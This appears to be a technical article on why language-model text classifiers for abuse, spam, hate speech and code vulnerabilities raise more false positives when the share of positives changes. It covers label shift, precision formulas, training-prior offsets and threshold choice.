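# False Positives in Finetuned and Zero-Shot Language-Model Classifiers When the Label Mix Changes

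## How finetuned and zero-shot language models classify, and how their errors are counted

A text classifier sorts text into categories, such as spam and non-spam messages, or program functions with and without a security flaw. Developers now build many classifiers from language models, which are neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words. When there are two categories, positive cases have the property the classifier looks for, such as abuse in a message, and negative cases lack it.

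Suppose a company finetunes a language model to catch abusive messages, which means training it further on labelled examples. It uses a benchmark in which half the messages are abusive. On 2,000 test messages from that benchmark, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 abusive messages and 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so 90% of the flagged messages are abusive. The company then runs the classifier on live traffic, where 5% of messages are abusive. Out of 2,000 live messages, 100 are abusive and 1,900 are harmless. If the error rates stay the same, the classifier flags 90 of the abusive messages and 190 of the harmless ones, so about two thirds of the flagged messages are false positives.

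The size of this effect depends on how often the classifier flags harmless messages. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did the same calculation for a finetuned spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. On a balanced test, the filter caught 98.66% of spam and flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages. They calculated that if spam made up 5% of traffic and those rates stayed the same, 86% of the messages it flagged would still be spam.

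### Three ways to make a classifier

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token, called its hidden state. One way to classify the text is to add a classification head, a small new layer that takes one hidden state, or the average of them all, and returns one number per class. The softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training runs labelled texts through the model in batches and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each text is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Full finetuning adjusts every weight in the model.

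Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, did this with two 400-million-parameter Ettin models to tell safe chatbot prompts from unsafe ones. One is an encoder, which reads a text in both directions, and its head takes the average hidden state. The other is a decoder, which reads from left to right as the models behind chatbots do, and its head takes the hidden state of the last token. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, explain that the last token is used because only its hidden state can draw on the entire text in a left-to-right model.

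Full finetuning is expensive for large models, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual cheaper substitute. It is a form of parameter-efficient finetuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones alone. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $W$ stays frozen, $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. The saving comes from a small rank $r$. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 holds about a million weights, while its two LoRA factors at $r = 16$ hold 32,768. Alderete and colleagues, who scale the update by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead, trained about 8 million adapter weights where full finetuning moved 396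 million.

LoRA settles which weights move and leaves open how the model gives its answer. A LoRA-tuned model can have a classification head, or it can learn to write the label as its next word, in which case the developer has to fix a short piece of text to stand for each class. Fully finetuned models offer the same choice. On the Ettin decoder it hardly mattered: replacing the head with a written verdict raised balanced accuracy by less than one percentage point under either kind of training, a difference too small to tell from chance. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, that of the positives and that of the negatives that a classifier gets right.)

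In zero-shot classification, the developer writes an instruction describing the classes and adds the text to be classified, without training the model on the task or giving it labelled examples. There are two common ways to get the classification. The simpler is to have the model generate "safe" or "unsafe", which gives a decision but no score. The other is to take the probabilities the model assigns to the two label words as its next token and rescale them to add up to one, which gives a graded score, as a classification head does. The choice of method can change accuracy slightly. Alderete and colleagues prompted Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured a balanced accuracy of 76.8% from the generated word and 78.9% from the label-word probabilities. Zero-shot classification also requires a model that already has some ability to do the task. Without any training,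 the two small Ettin models scored 51.5% and 48.0% from their label-word probabilities, about what guessing would score.

Typed decision models, a newer kind of product, build the second readout into their interface. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes them as models that generate no text and return a probability for each option that the caller defines. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. It is still an open question whether such a model can replace a finetuned classifier. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tests this by substituting Jev into the experiments of 24 published papers, prompted with each paper's own label definitions.

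### Scores, thresholds and the four kinds of outcome

Most of these classifiers give each case a score, normally the estimated probability that the case is positive. The classifier flags every case whose score is at or above a threshold. With two classes, picking the more likely one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran Jev at that default threshold on 7,270 functions from open-source software, 322 of which had a recorded vulnerability. Their counts fill the four cells of a confusion matrix.

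| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 283 true positives | 3,748 false positives | 4,031 |
| Not flagged | 39 false negatives | 3,200 true negatives | 3,239 |
| Total | 322 | 6,948 | 7,270 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) comes from the column of positive cases and is the share of them that the classifier flags, here 283 of the 322 vulnerable functions, or 88%. The false-positive rate (FPR) comes from the column of negative cases and is the share of them that it flags, here 3,748 of the 6,948 functions that are not vulnerable, or 54%. Precision comes from the top row and is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 283 of 4,031, or 7%. People who complain of "too many false positives" sometimes mean a high FPR and sometimes low precision. A classifier can have low precision without a high FPR, as the abuse filter did.

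The bottom row gives the prevalence (π), the share of all cases that are truly positive, which is 4.4% here. The over-prediction ratio is the share of cases flagged divided by the prevalence. Jev flagged 4,031 functions in a set that contained 322 vulnerable ones, a ratio of 12.5. The abuse filter's ratio was exactly 1 on its benchmark and 2.8 on live traffic.

All of these figures except the prevalence depend on the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues raised it until Jev flagged no more than 1% of the sound functions, false positives fell from 3,748 to 58 and true positives from 283 to 7. Researchers use ROC-AUC to compare models without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Jev's ROC-AUC on these functions was 0.743, so in about three out of four random pairs of one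 vulnerable and one sound function, it scored the vulnerable one higher.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises and the order stays the same, ROC-AUC does not change, but more negatives cross a fixed threshold and become false positives. Calibration concerns the size of the scores. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are positive. Jev's default result shows poor calibration. If a calibrated model flags only cases it scores above 0.5, more than half of them should be positive, but only 7% of the cases Jev flagged were. Finetuned models' scores can be distorted for a different reason, which is that they come to reflect the label mix of the training data, called the training prior.

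### Why benchmarks have so many positives

Dataset builders look for likely positives, and for negatives that resemble them, partly because labeling random examples is expensive when positives are rare. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, consider a class that makes up one example in 10,000. Annotators who label at random will read 10,000 examples, on average, for each positive. Mussmann and colleagues add that many builders aim for balance simply because it makes training easier.

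A balanced test also makes accuracy, the share of correct decisions, easy to interpret. A program that always answers "negative" scores 50% on a balanced test but much higher on one that is mostly negatives. In *ToxicChat* (2023), a benchmark of real users' prompts to a chatbot, 7.3% of the prompts are toxic, so answering "safe" every time is 92.7% accurate. *VulValidate* (2026), an audit of the labels in vulnerability datasets, reports finetuned text models with over 96% accuracy on a collection in which 97% of the functions are not vulnerable. The best of these models finds only 40% of the vulnerable functions, and only 45% of its alarms are correct.

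Research on vulnerable code uses both balanced and imbalanced datasets. Among the collections of C and C++ functions in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023), Devign and the D2A leaderboard set are balanced, while Big-Vul and ReVeal are not. The share of vulnerable functions can vary widely within a single study. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) uses one dataset in which 12,460 of 27,318 functions (46%) are vulnerable and another in which 6,968 of 235,768 (3%) are.

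The share of positives that deployed systems meet is harder to establish, because someone has to label a random sample of real traffic. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for hate speech in *HATEDAY*. They took 240,000 tweets at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three annotators read each one. Hate speech averaged 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. For text-message spam, Salman and colleagues cite two conflicting estimates, 13.4% in a collection from 2012 and a recent figure of 35% of all messages sent worldwide. Some published rates are also partly artificial. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) report 7.18% unsafe prompts in their Taiwanese dataset and call this a real-world distribution, but a language model wrote 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, and the team assembled the final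 mix to resemble ToxicChat's.

A stream's prevalence also does not stay the same for long. Iqbal and colleagues imagine a bank that sorts incoming messages, where the share of complaints rises from one in ten to four in ten after a service outage. If the complaints and the other messages are each of the same kind as before, this is a pure label shift, meaning that only the label mix has changed.

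### Two beliefs about finetuning and prompting

A common view is that finetuned models over-predict positives once the data shift, while zero-shot models stay steadier. Published results support both claims, though these results do not all concern the same thing.

Mussmann and colleagues finetuned four models from the widely used BERT family of encoders to recognise when two questions on the website Quora ask the same thing. On the roughly balanced benchmark, the best model was right 84% of the time. They then tested the models on all possible pairs of test questions, where about one pair in 190,000 is a match. At the threshold that recovers 20% of the matches, the highest precision any model reached was 3.5%. Together, these figures imply an FPR of about three in 100,000 negatives. Nearly any classifier would have poor precision when matches are this rare, so the low precision alone cannot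 show that finetuning caused it.

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with LoRA on C and C++ code and tested it on Java. Its FPR was 76% before tuning, 87% after about 3,100 training examples and 100% after about 70,700. Rare positives cannot explain the rise, since slightly more than half of the Java test cases are vulnerable, but the negatives had changed from C and C++ code in training to Java code in testing.

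The second half of the view goes back at least to work on images. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) observed that large pretrained vision models have consistent accuracy across different sets of images when used zero-shot, and that finetuning often reduces this robustness. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found that, among language models with equal scores on familiar data, those used zero-shot or with a few examples in the prompt did better on unfamiliar data than finetuned models. Parameter-efficient methods were not noticeably more or less robust than full finetuning. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, favours zero-shot use over finetuning on data from another domain. None of these three results measures false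 positives or the effect of changing the label mix. They support a general belief about robustness, which people then apply to rare positives.

"Steadier" may mean that a model's results change less between the benchmark and deployment, or that the model raises fewer false alarms once deployed. For example, a finetuned classifier might have an FPR of 2% on its benchmark and 6% in deployment, while a prompted one has 20% in both. The prompted model is steadier in the first sense but much worse in the second.

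Real comparisons split in the same way. Tonneau and colleagues scored hate-speech detectors by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and falls as hate speech becomes rarer, even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. From academic datasets to random English tweets, the zero-shot model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.8% to 4.6%, and Perspective, a detector trained on labelled data, fell from 58.9% to 10.1%. Llama lost fewer points, but Perspective kept a larger fraction of its original score and still scored more than twice as high as Llama on the tweets. In the Java experiment, untuned Qwen3-8B raised fewer false alarms than its tuned versions but still flagged three quarters of the safe code. The other model Chen and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99.4% of the safe code zero-shot and 98.3% after the smaller round of tuning.

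## What a change in the share of positives does to a fixed classifier

When Tonneau and colleagues moved hate-speech detectors from academic datasets to random tweets, hate speech was rarer and the texts were different. The fall in average precision combines the effects of both changes. Separating these effects requires exact definitions of what can change between a benchmark and deployment.

### Kinds of shift

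Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Write $p$ for probabilities on the benchmark and $q$ for probabilities in deployment. Then $p(y)$ is the label mix, and $p(x \mid y)$ is how often each text occurs among the cases of one class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define label shift as a change in which $q(y)$ differs from $p(y)$ while

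$$q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$$

for every text and every label. For the abuse filter, this means that abusive messages become rarer while the abusive and the harmless messages each stay the same in kind.

Three other changes are easy to confuse with this one.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for an abuse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | the label mix, $p(y)$ | the texts within each class, $p(x \mid y)$ | Moderators ban half of the abusive accounts, chosen at random |
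| Covariate shift | the mix of texts, $p(x)$ | the chance that a given text is positive, $p(y \mid x)$ | The platform opens a sports forum, and more messages are about matches |
| Concept shift | the chance that a given text is positive, $p(y \mid x)$ | the mix of texts, $p(x)$ | The company decides that insults to politicians no longer count as abuse |
| Change in the negatives | the negative texts, $p(x \mid y=0)$ | the positive texts, $p(x \mid y=1)$ | Users start to quote abuse they have received when they ask for help |

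New topics are a common source of new negatives. In *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chatbot that was trained to recognise requests such as "book flight" and "check weather" and is then asked to play music. For a classifier that detects flight bookings, the music requests are a kind of negative that was absent from its training data.

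Researchers have used these terms inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected conflicting definitions of covariate shift, including two from a single paper. They use "concept shift" more broadly than the table does. In tasks where the class gives rise to the text, they use it for any change in $p(x \mid y)$ that leaves the label mix the same, which would include a change in the negatives. They don't name the cases where the label mix and the texts within the classes both change, and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". A classifier moved from a balanced benchmark to live traffic can easily face both changes.

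Under label shift, the probability that an ambiguous text is positive changes with the share of positives. Suppose a certain phrase is nine times as common in abusive messages as in harmless ones. On a balanced benchmark, 90% of the messages with that phrase are abusive. If abuse falls to 5% of traffic and nothing else changes, only 32% of them are abusive. Under covariate shift, the figure would have stayed at 90%. Lipton and colleagues give a medical example, in which a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic. A score calibrated on the benchmark is therefore too high after positives become rarer, but developers can correct it if they know or can estimate the new label mix. The two shifts coincide only when the text completely determines the label, because $p(y \mid x)$ is then 0 or 1 at any prevalence.

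### Why the error rates do not move

Under pure label shift, the TPR and FPR of a fixed classifier cannot change. Let $A$ be the set of texts that the classifier flags. Then

$$\text{TPR in deployment} = q(x \in A \mid y=1) = p(x \in A \mid y=1) = \text{TPR on the benchmark},$$

$$\text{FPR in deployment} = q(x \in A \mid y=0) = p(x \in A \mid y=0) = \text{FPR on the benchmark}.$$

The middle step in each line is the definition of label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes.

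The proof does not depend on how the classifier came to flag the texts in $A$, so it applies to fully finetuned, LoRA-tuned and prompted models. It also applies to a model that samples its answers at random, if one averages over the sampling. ROC-AUC does not change either, because the scores within each class keep the same distribution.

A classifier is fixed only if its weights, prompt and threshold stay the same and its decision on one text does not depend on which other texts arrive with it. Putting twenty messages into one prompt may break this condition, because the model can compare them with each other. Resetting the threshold each day to flag the top 5% of scores also breaks it.

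Rare positives alone therefore cannot raise a finetuned model's FPR. The model may have a high FPR because of the label mix it was trained on, but that FPR would already be visible on the benchmark's negatives. If the measured FPR rises between the benchmark and deployment by more than sampling noise, the negatives have probably changed or there is a problem with their labels.

Sampling noise is easy to estimate. Suppose the abuse filter flags 100 of 1,000 harmless messages on the benchmark (10%) and 266 of 1,900 in live traffic (14%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. TPR is harder to check when positives are rare. The same live sample would contain only 100 abusive messages, so a measured TPR of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

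Labelling errors can make the measured FPR change with the share of positives, even when the annotators work exactly as before. Suppose they mislabel one abusive message in ten as harmless, regardless of what the filter decided. The filter flags most of those messages, and each one counts as a false positive. With a true TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 10%, the measured FPR would be 17% on balanced data but 10.4% when 5% of messages are abusive, so the filter would look better when positives are rarer.

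The bias can also run the other way if reviewers read only the flagged messages, because any abuse that the filter missed then counts as harmless. The measured FPR of the same filter would rise from 9.1% on balanced data to 9.9% at 5% prevalence. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes this problem in medical screening trials, where missed cases inflate the measured specificity (one minus the FPR), more so when the disease is common. In the abuse example, the effect is under one percentage point, too small to explain a large rise in false positives.

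### What happens to precision and the number of flags

The error rates stay the same under label shift, but the classifier applies them to different numbers of positives and negatives. Out of $N$ cases, $\pi N$ are positive and the classifier flags $\text{TPR} \cdot \pi N$ of them. It also flags $\text{FPR} \cdot (1-\pi)N$ of the negatives. Dividing the true positives by everything flagged gives

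$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Dividing the share of cases flagged by the share truly positive gives

$$\text{over-prediction ratio} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{\pi} = \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the abuse filter flags $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$ items per actual positive at a prevalence of 0.5 and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 19 = 2.8$ at 0.05, although the model has not changed.

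Salman and colleagues also applied the precision formula at 10% and 20% spam, keeping their filter's TPR at 98.66% and FPR at 0.82%. The table shows their rounded results beside those of the abuse filter, along with the over-prediction ratios calculated from the same error rates.

| Prevalence | Abuse filter: precision | Abuse filter: over-prediction ratio | Spam filter: precision | Spam filter: over-prediction ratio |
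|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 | 99.2% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 69% | 1.3 | 96.8% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.8 | 93.0% | 1.06 |
| 5% | 32% | 2.8 | 86.4% | 1.14 |

The spam filter does much better because its FPR is so low. This is clearer if the formula is written in odds, meaning the number of true positives for each false positive:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

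Medical researchers call $\text{TPR}/\text{FPR}$ the positive likelihood ratio. It is 9 for the abuse filter and about 120 for the spam filter. More than half the flags are correct only if this ratio exceeds the number of negatives per positive. Hate speech made up 0.7% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues sampled, or one tweet in about 143, so a hate-speech detector would need a ratio above 142. If it had the spam filter's error rates, slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) try to predict events such as cardiac arrests from hospital notes. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, they point out that precision falls towards zero as positives become rarer, unless the FPR is extremely small.

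Classifiers with similar accuracy on a balanced test can have very different false positive rates. Salman and colleagues also tested Mezo, a messaging app with a built-in spam filter, and a free spam model from Hugging Face. Mezo had 94% accuracy and the Hugging Face model had 95%, and Mezo caught slightly more spam. But Mezo flagged 4.09% of legitimate messages, while the Hugging Face model flagged only 0.64%. At 5% spam, those rates imply a precision of 54% for Mezo and 88% for the Hugging Face model.

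The over-prediction ratio has one more property that matters for claims about finetuned models. It equals 1 when the classifier makes as many false positives as false negatives, which happens at a prevalence of

$$\pi^* = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1 - \text{TPR})}.$$

When the share of positives is below $\pi^*$, the classifier flags too many cases, and when it is above $\pi^*$, too few. For the abuse filter $\pi^*$ is 50%, and for the spam filter it is 38%. So whether a model over-predicts depends on the share of positives. An imperfect prompted model also has a $\pi^*$, and will over-predict in any stream where the share of positives is lower than that.

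The precision of 86.36% at 5% spam is uncertain because the filter's FPR is based on only 41 false positives among the 5,000 legitimate messages in Salman and colleagues' test set. Given the sampling noise in a count that small, the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.1%, which corresponds to a precision at 5% spam from about 90% down to 82%.

The larger assumption is that live messages resemble the test messages. Salman and colleagues checked this for spam by running an earlier version of their detector, not yet trained on disguised spam, on 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024. It caught 910. But the FPR can't be measured on that collection because it contains no legitimate messages, and at 5% spam the precision depends mostly on the FPR. If the filter flagged 3% of legitimate messages in live traffic, its precision would be 63%. They also kept the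 filter's threshold unchanged. They leave to future work how to tune their detectors for low prevalence, where false alarms do more harm than missed spam.

### When label shift is a fair assumption

One argument for expecting $p(x \mid y)$ to stay the same starts from an assumption that Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) make in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If so, $p(x \mid y)$ should stay the same when the label causes the input. They call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and their example is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If people start to write more 7s, each 7 should look much as before, so the change is a label shift. If instead the input causes the label, $p(y \mid x)$ should stay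 the same, and a change in the inputs is a covariate shift.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks this way. It classes review sentiment as anticausal because the writer's opinion comes first and produces the review. Recognising what a user wants can be causal or anticausal. The intent causes the text if writers state their intent before they write, but the text causes the label if other people assign an intent after reading it.

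By the same reasoning, spam looks anticausal, because someone wants to sell or steal something and then writes a message to do it. Vulnerable code looks causal, because whether a function has a flaw depends on its code. Abuse is somewhere in between, because a writer's hostility may produce the message, but the label usually records what annotators thought when they read it.

Experts do not always agree on the causal direction, even for similar tasks. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit-card fraud as a typical case where the input determines the class, since the user's behaviour decides whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, treat the class as determining the input in mobile-phone fraud, since fraudsters and legitimate customers are two populations that each produce their own behaviour. The second description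 seems more useful for predicting what happens when fraud becomes more common, but neither is plainly wrong. The causal argument is a reason to expect label shift in some tasks, but it cannot establish that the shift has occurred.

In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) warned against assuming that error rates carry over to a new label mix, because the inputs may cause the class, or the class may contain subgroups whose frequencies change at different rates. In reply, Fawcett and Flach said they thought the warning was overstated and gave infectious disease as a counterexample. An epidemic produces more patients, but unless the organism mutates, the patients have the same symptoms in the same proportions. But they conceded the point about subgroups, even for tasks where the class produces the input. For example, legitimate phone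 customers include businesses and teenagers, who use their phones differently, and a promotion may bring in more of one than the other.

The effect of subgroups can be large. The FPR is an average over the kinds of negatives, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_j w_j\,\text{FPR}_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the share of negatives that belong to subgroup $j$. Suppose 80% of harmless messages are small talk, of which the abuse filter flags 2%, and 20% are heated arguments, of which it flags 42%. The overall FPR is 10%. If heated arguments grow to 40% of harmless messages, the FPR rises to 18%, although the filter treats each kind of message exactly as before. At 5% prevalence, its precision drops from 32% to 21%.

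Positives can change in kind too, especially when the people who write them want to avoid detection. Spam may be anticausal, but its senders can still change how they write it. In Salman and colleagues' tests, the detector not trained on disguised spam caught 99% of a sample of ordinary spam, but 41% when they replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.

Labels that mark a cut-off on a scale cause a different problem. Abuse runs from mild rudeness to threats, and a policy sets the cut-off somewhere in between. Diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure are also defined by a cut-off, and *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that medical tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. In a healthier population, a larger share of the people with the disease are barely past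 it, and a smaller share of the healthy people are close to it. Both TPR and FPR therefore fall as the disease becomes rarer. In a review of 23 meta-analyses that the paper cites, about one in three showed a significant link between prevalence and error rates. In pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point rise in prevalence. If abuse behaves like this, a filter's FPR should fall as its platform becomes more civil. Reports that finetuned models raise more false alarms after deployment would then need another explanation.

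How researchers choose the test cases can matter more than any of this. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection, tried on 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic. The test had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3% in this group, but 72% and 8% in the general population, where many cases are less clear-cut. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, the test's precision would be 78% based on the hospital figures and 50% based on the population figures. A text benchmark that takes its positives from a collection of reported abuse and its negatives from news articles would have the same flaw.

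A researcher can guarantee label shift, whatever caused the labels, by labeling a random sample of live traffic, then keeping all the positives and a random selection of the negatives. Within each class, the cases are then the same in kind as in the traffic, and only the label mix differs, so the benchmark's TPR and FPR apply to that traffic, up to sampling noise. But if the dataset builders chose negatives that resemble positives, a classifier will usually flag more of them than of ordinary negatives, so its FPR may well be lower on live traffic than on the benchmark.

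## The label mix that finetuning builds into a model's scores

Label shift cannot raise a finetuned model's FPR, but training on a balanced benchmark can make it high from the start. During finetuning, a model learns both what positives look like and how common they are in its training data, so the usual threshold of 0.5 suits only that label mix.

### Where the offset comes from

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the training texts with a certain content are positive, and that the model gives them all the probability $p$. Their average cross-entropy loss is

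$$-\eta \ln p - (1-\eta)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = \eta$. With enough data and flexibility, the model's score for a text $x$ should therefore approach $p(y=1 \mid x)$, the true share of positives among such texts in the training data. Bayes' rule splits the odds of that probability into two factors. Taking logarithms gives

$$s(x) = \ln\frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=0 \mid x)} = \ln\frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}.$$

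The left side is the log-odds of the score. For a classification head with two outputs, it is the difference between the two numbers that go into the softmax. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the text is among positives than among negatives. Label shift does not affect it. The second term is the log-odds of the training prior, a constant that the model adds to the log-odds of every text.

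For a new prevalence, only that constant has to change:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x) + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}.$$

If the training data were 50% positive and the live traffic is 5% positive, the offset is $-\ln 19$, or about $-2.94$. It lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.32, the same drop as for the phrase that was nine times as common in abusive messages. A text needs a score of 0.95 before correction, or odds of 19 to 1, to reach 0.5 after it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 therefore gives the same decisions as correcting every score and keeping the threshold at 0.5. Later sections explain how to do either when the new prevalence is unknown.

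The derivation holds regardless of which weights the training changes. In a classification head, a single bias term can absorb the constant. A LoRA-tuned model that generates its label as text can absorb it by making one label word more probable on every input. A prompted model has not been trained on the task's label mix, although it may lean towards one answer for other reasons (its implicit prior).

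### What the right threshold costs in recall

Suppose a model reduces each message to one number $z$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean 0 for harmless messages and mean 2 for abusive ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then $2z - 2$. On balanced data, the score passes 0.5 when this ratio is zero, at $z = 1$. At 5% prevalence, the ratio has to reach $\ln 19$, which happens at $z = 2.47$. The table applies both thresholds to 2,000 live messages, of which 100 are abusive.

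| | Threshold for 50% prevalence ($z = 1$) | Threshold for 5% prevalence ($z = 2.47$) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| Abusive messages caught | 84 | 32 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 301 | 13 |
| Precision | 22% | 71% |
| Over-prediction ratio | 3.9 | 0.45 |

The higher threshold removes almost all of the false positives, but the filter now misses two thirds of the abuse. It makes 81 errors in total, compared with 317 at the old threshold and 100 for a filter that flags nothing. No other threshold would make fewer errors, because the two groups of messages overlap too much. The ROC-AUC is 0.92 at either threshold.

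Few moderators would accept a TPR of 0.32, and they may be right to reject it. A threshold of 0.5 on correct probabilities minimises the number of errors, which is the right goal only if a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is $k$ times as bad, the filter should flag a message whenever the odds of abuse exceed 1 to $k$. With $k = 19$, the threshold at 5% prevalence returns to $z = 1$. Training on a balanced set therefore has the same effect on decisions as treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody intended that.

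TPR falls much less when the model separates the classes well. With means of 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 2, the same change of threshold lowers TPR from 99.4% to 97.2% and FPR from 0.6% to 0.1%. The offset is still $-\ln 19$, but few messages score close enough to the threshold for it to change the decision.

### Whether real networks learn this probability

The derivation assumes that the model learns true probabilities, but large networks often do not. A training set rarely contains the same text twice with different labels, so the observed share of positives for any one text is almost always 0 or 1. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can fit all those labels and then keep lowering its training loss by making every score more extreme. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) describes earlier work which noted that, past this point,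 the loss on unseen data begins to rise while the error rate often continues to fall. The model's probabilities become less accurate even though it often classifies more texts correctly.

Overconfidence makes the $-\ln 19$ correction too small. Suppose training on balanced data has doubled every log-odds. A text that should score 0.90 then scores 0.99, and subtracting $\ln 19$ brings it down to 0.81 instead of 0.32, so the filter still flags it. The right threshold for this model's uncorrected scores is 0.997, not 0.95, so the formula alone would leave too many false positives. Doubling the log-odds doesn't change how the model ranks texts, so a developer could still find the right threshold using labelled live data.

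Byrd and Lipton's own experiments raise a more basic doubt. They studied importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, in this case one set only by the example's class. If the model learns true probabilities, a weight of $w_1$ on positives and $w_0$ on negatives should add $\ln(w_1/w_0)$ to every log-odds, just as a change in the training mix would. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios as large as 256 to 1, which should move the log-odds by 5.5. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was indistinguishable from the unweighted result for most of the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on individual test images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

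The same happened when they finetuned BERT, without weight decay, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. Weight decay is a common setting that penalises large model weights. On the images, this penalty restored part of the class weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A developer would therefore have to tune an unrelated setting to get the intended effect from the class weights, and Byrd and Lipton considered this the wrong way to control it.

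Their explanation is that a network which already classifies every training example correctly has no errors left to trade off between the classes. For simple linear models, theorists had proved that training on such data converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Weighting the examples differently doesn't move that boundary, because its position depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the weights lose their influence. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists attempted remedies, including "importance tempering", a method for improving the decision boundaries of very large networks.

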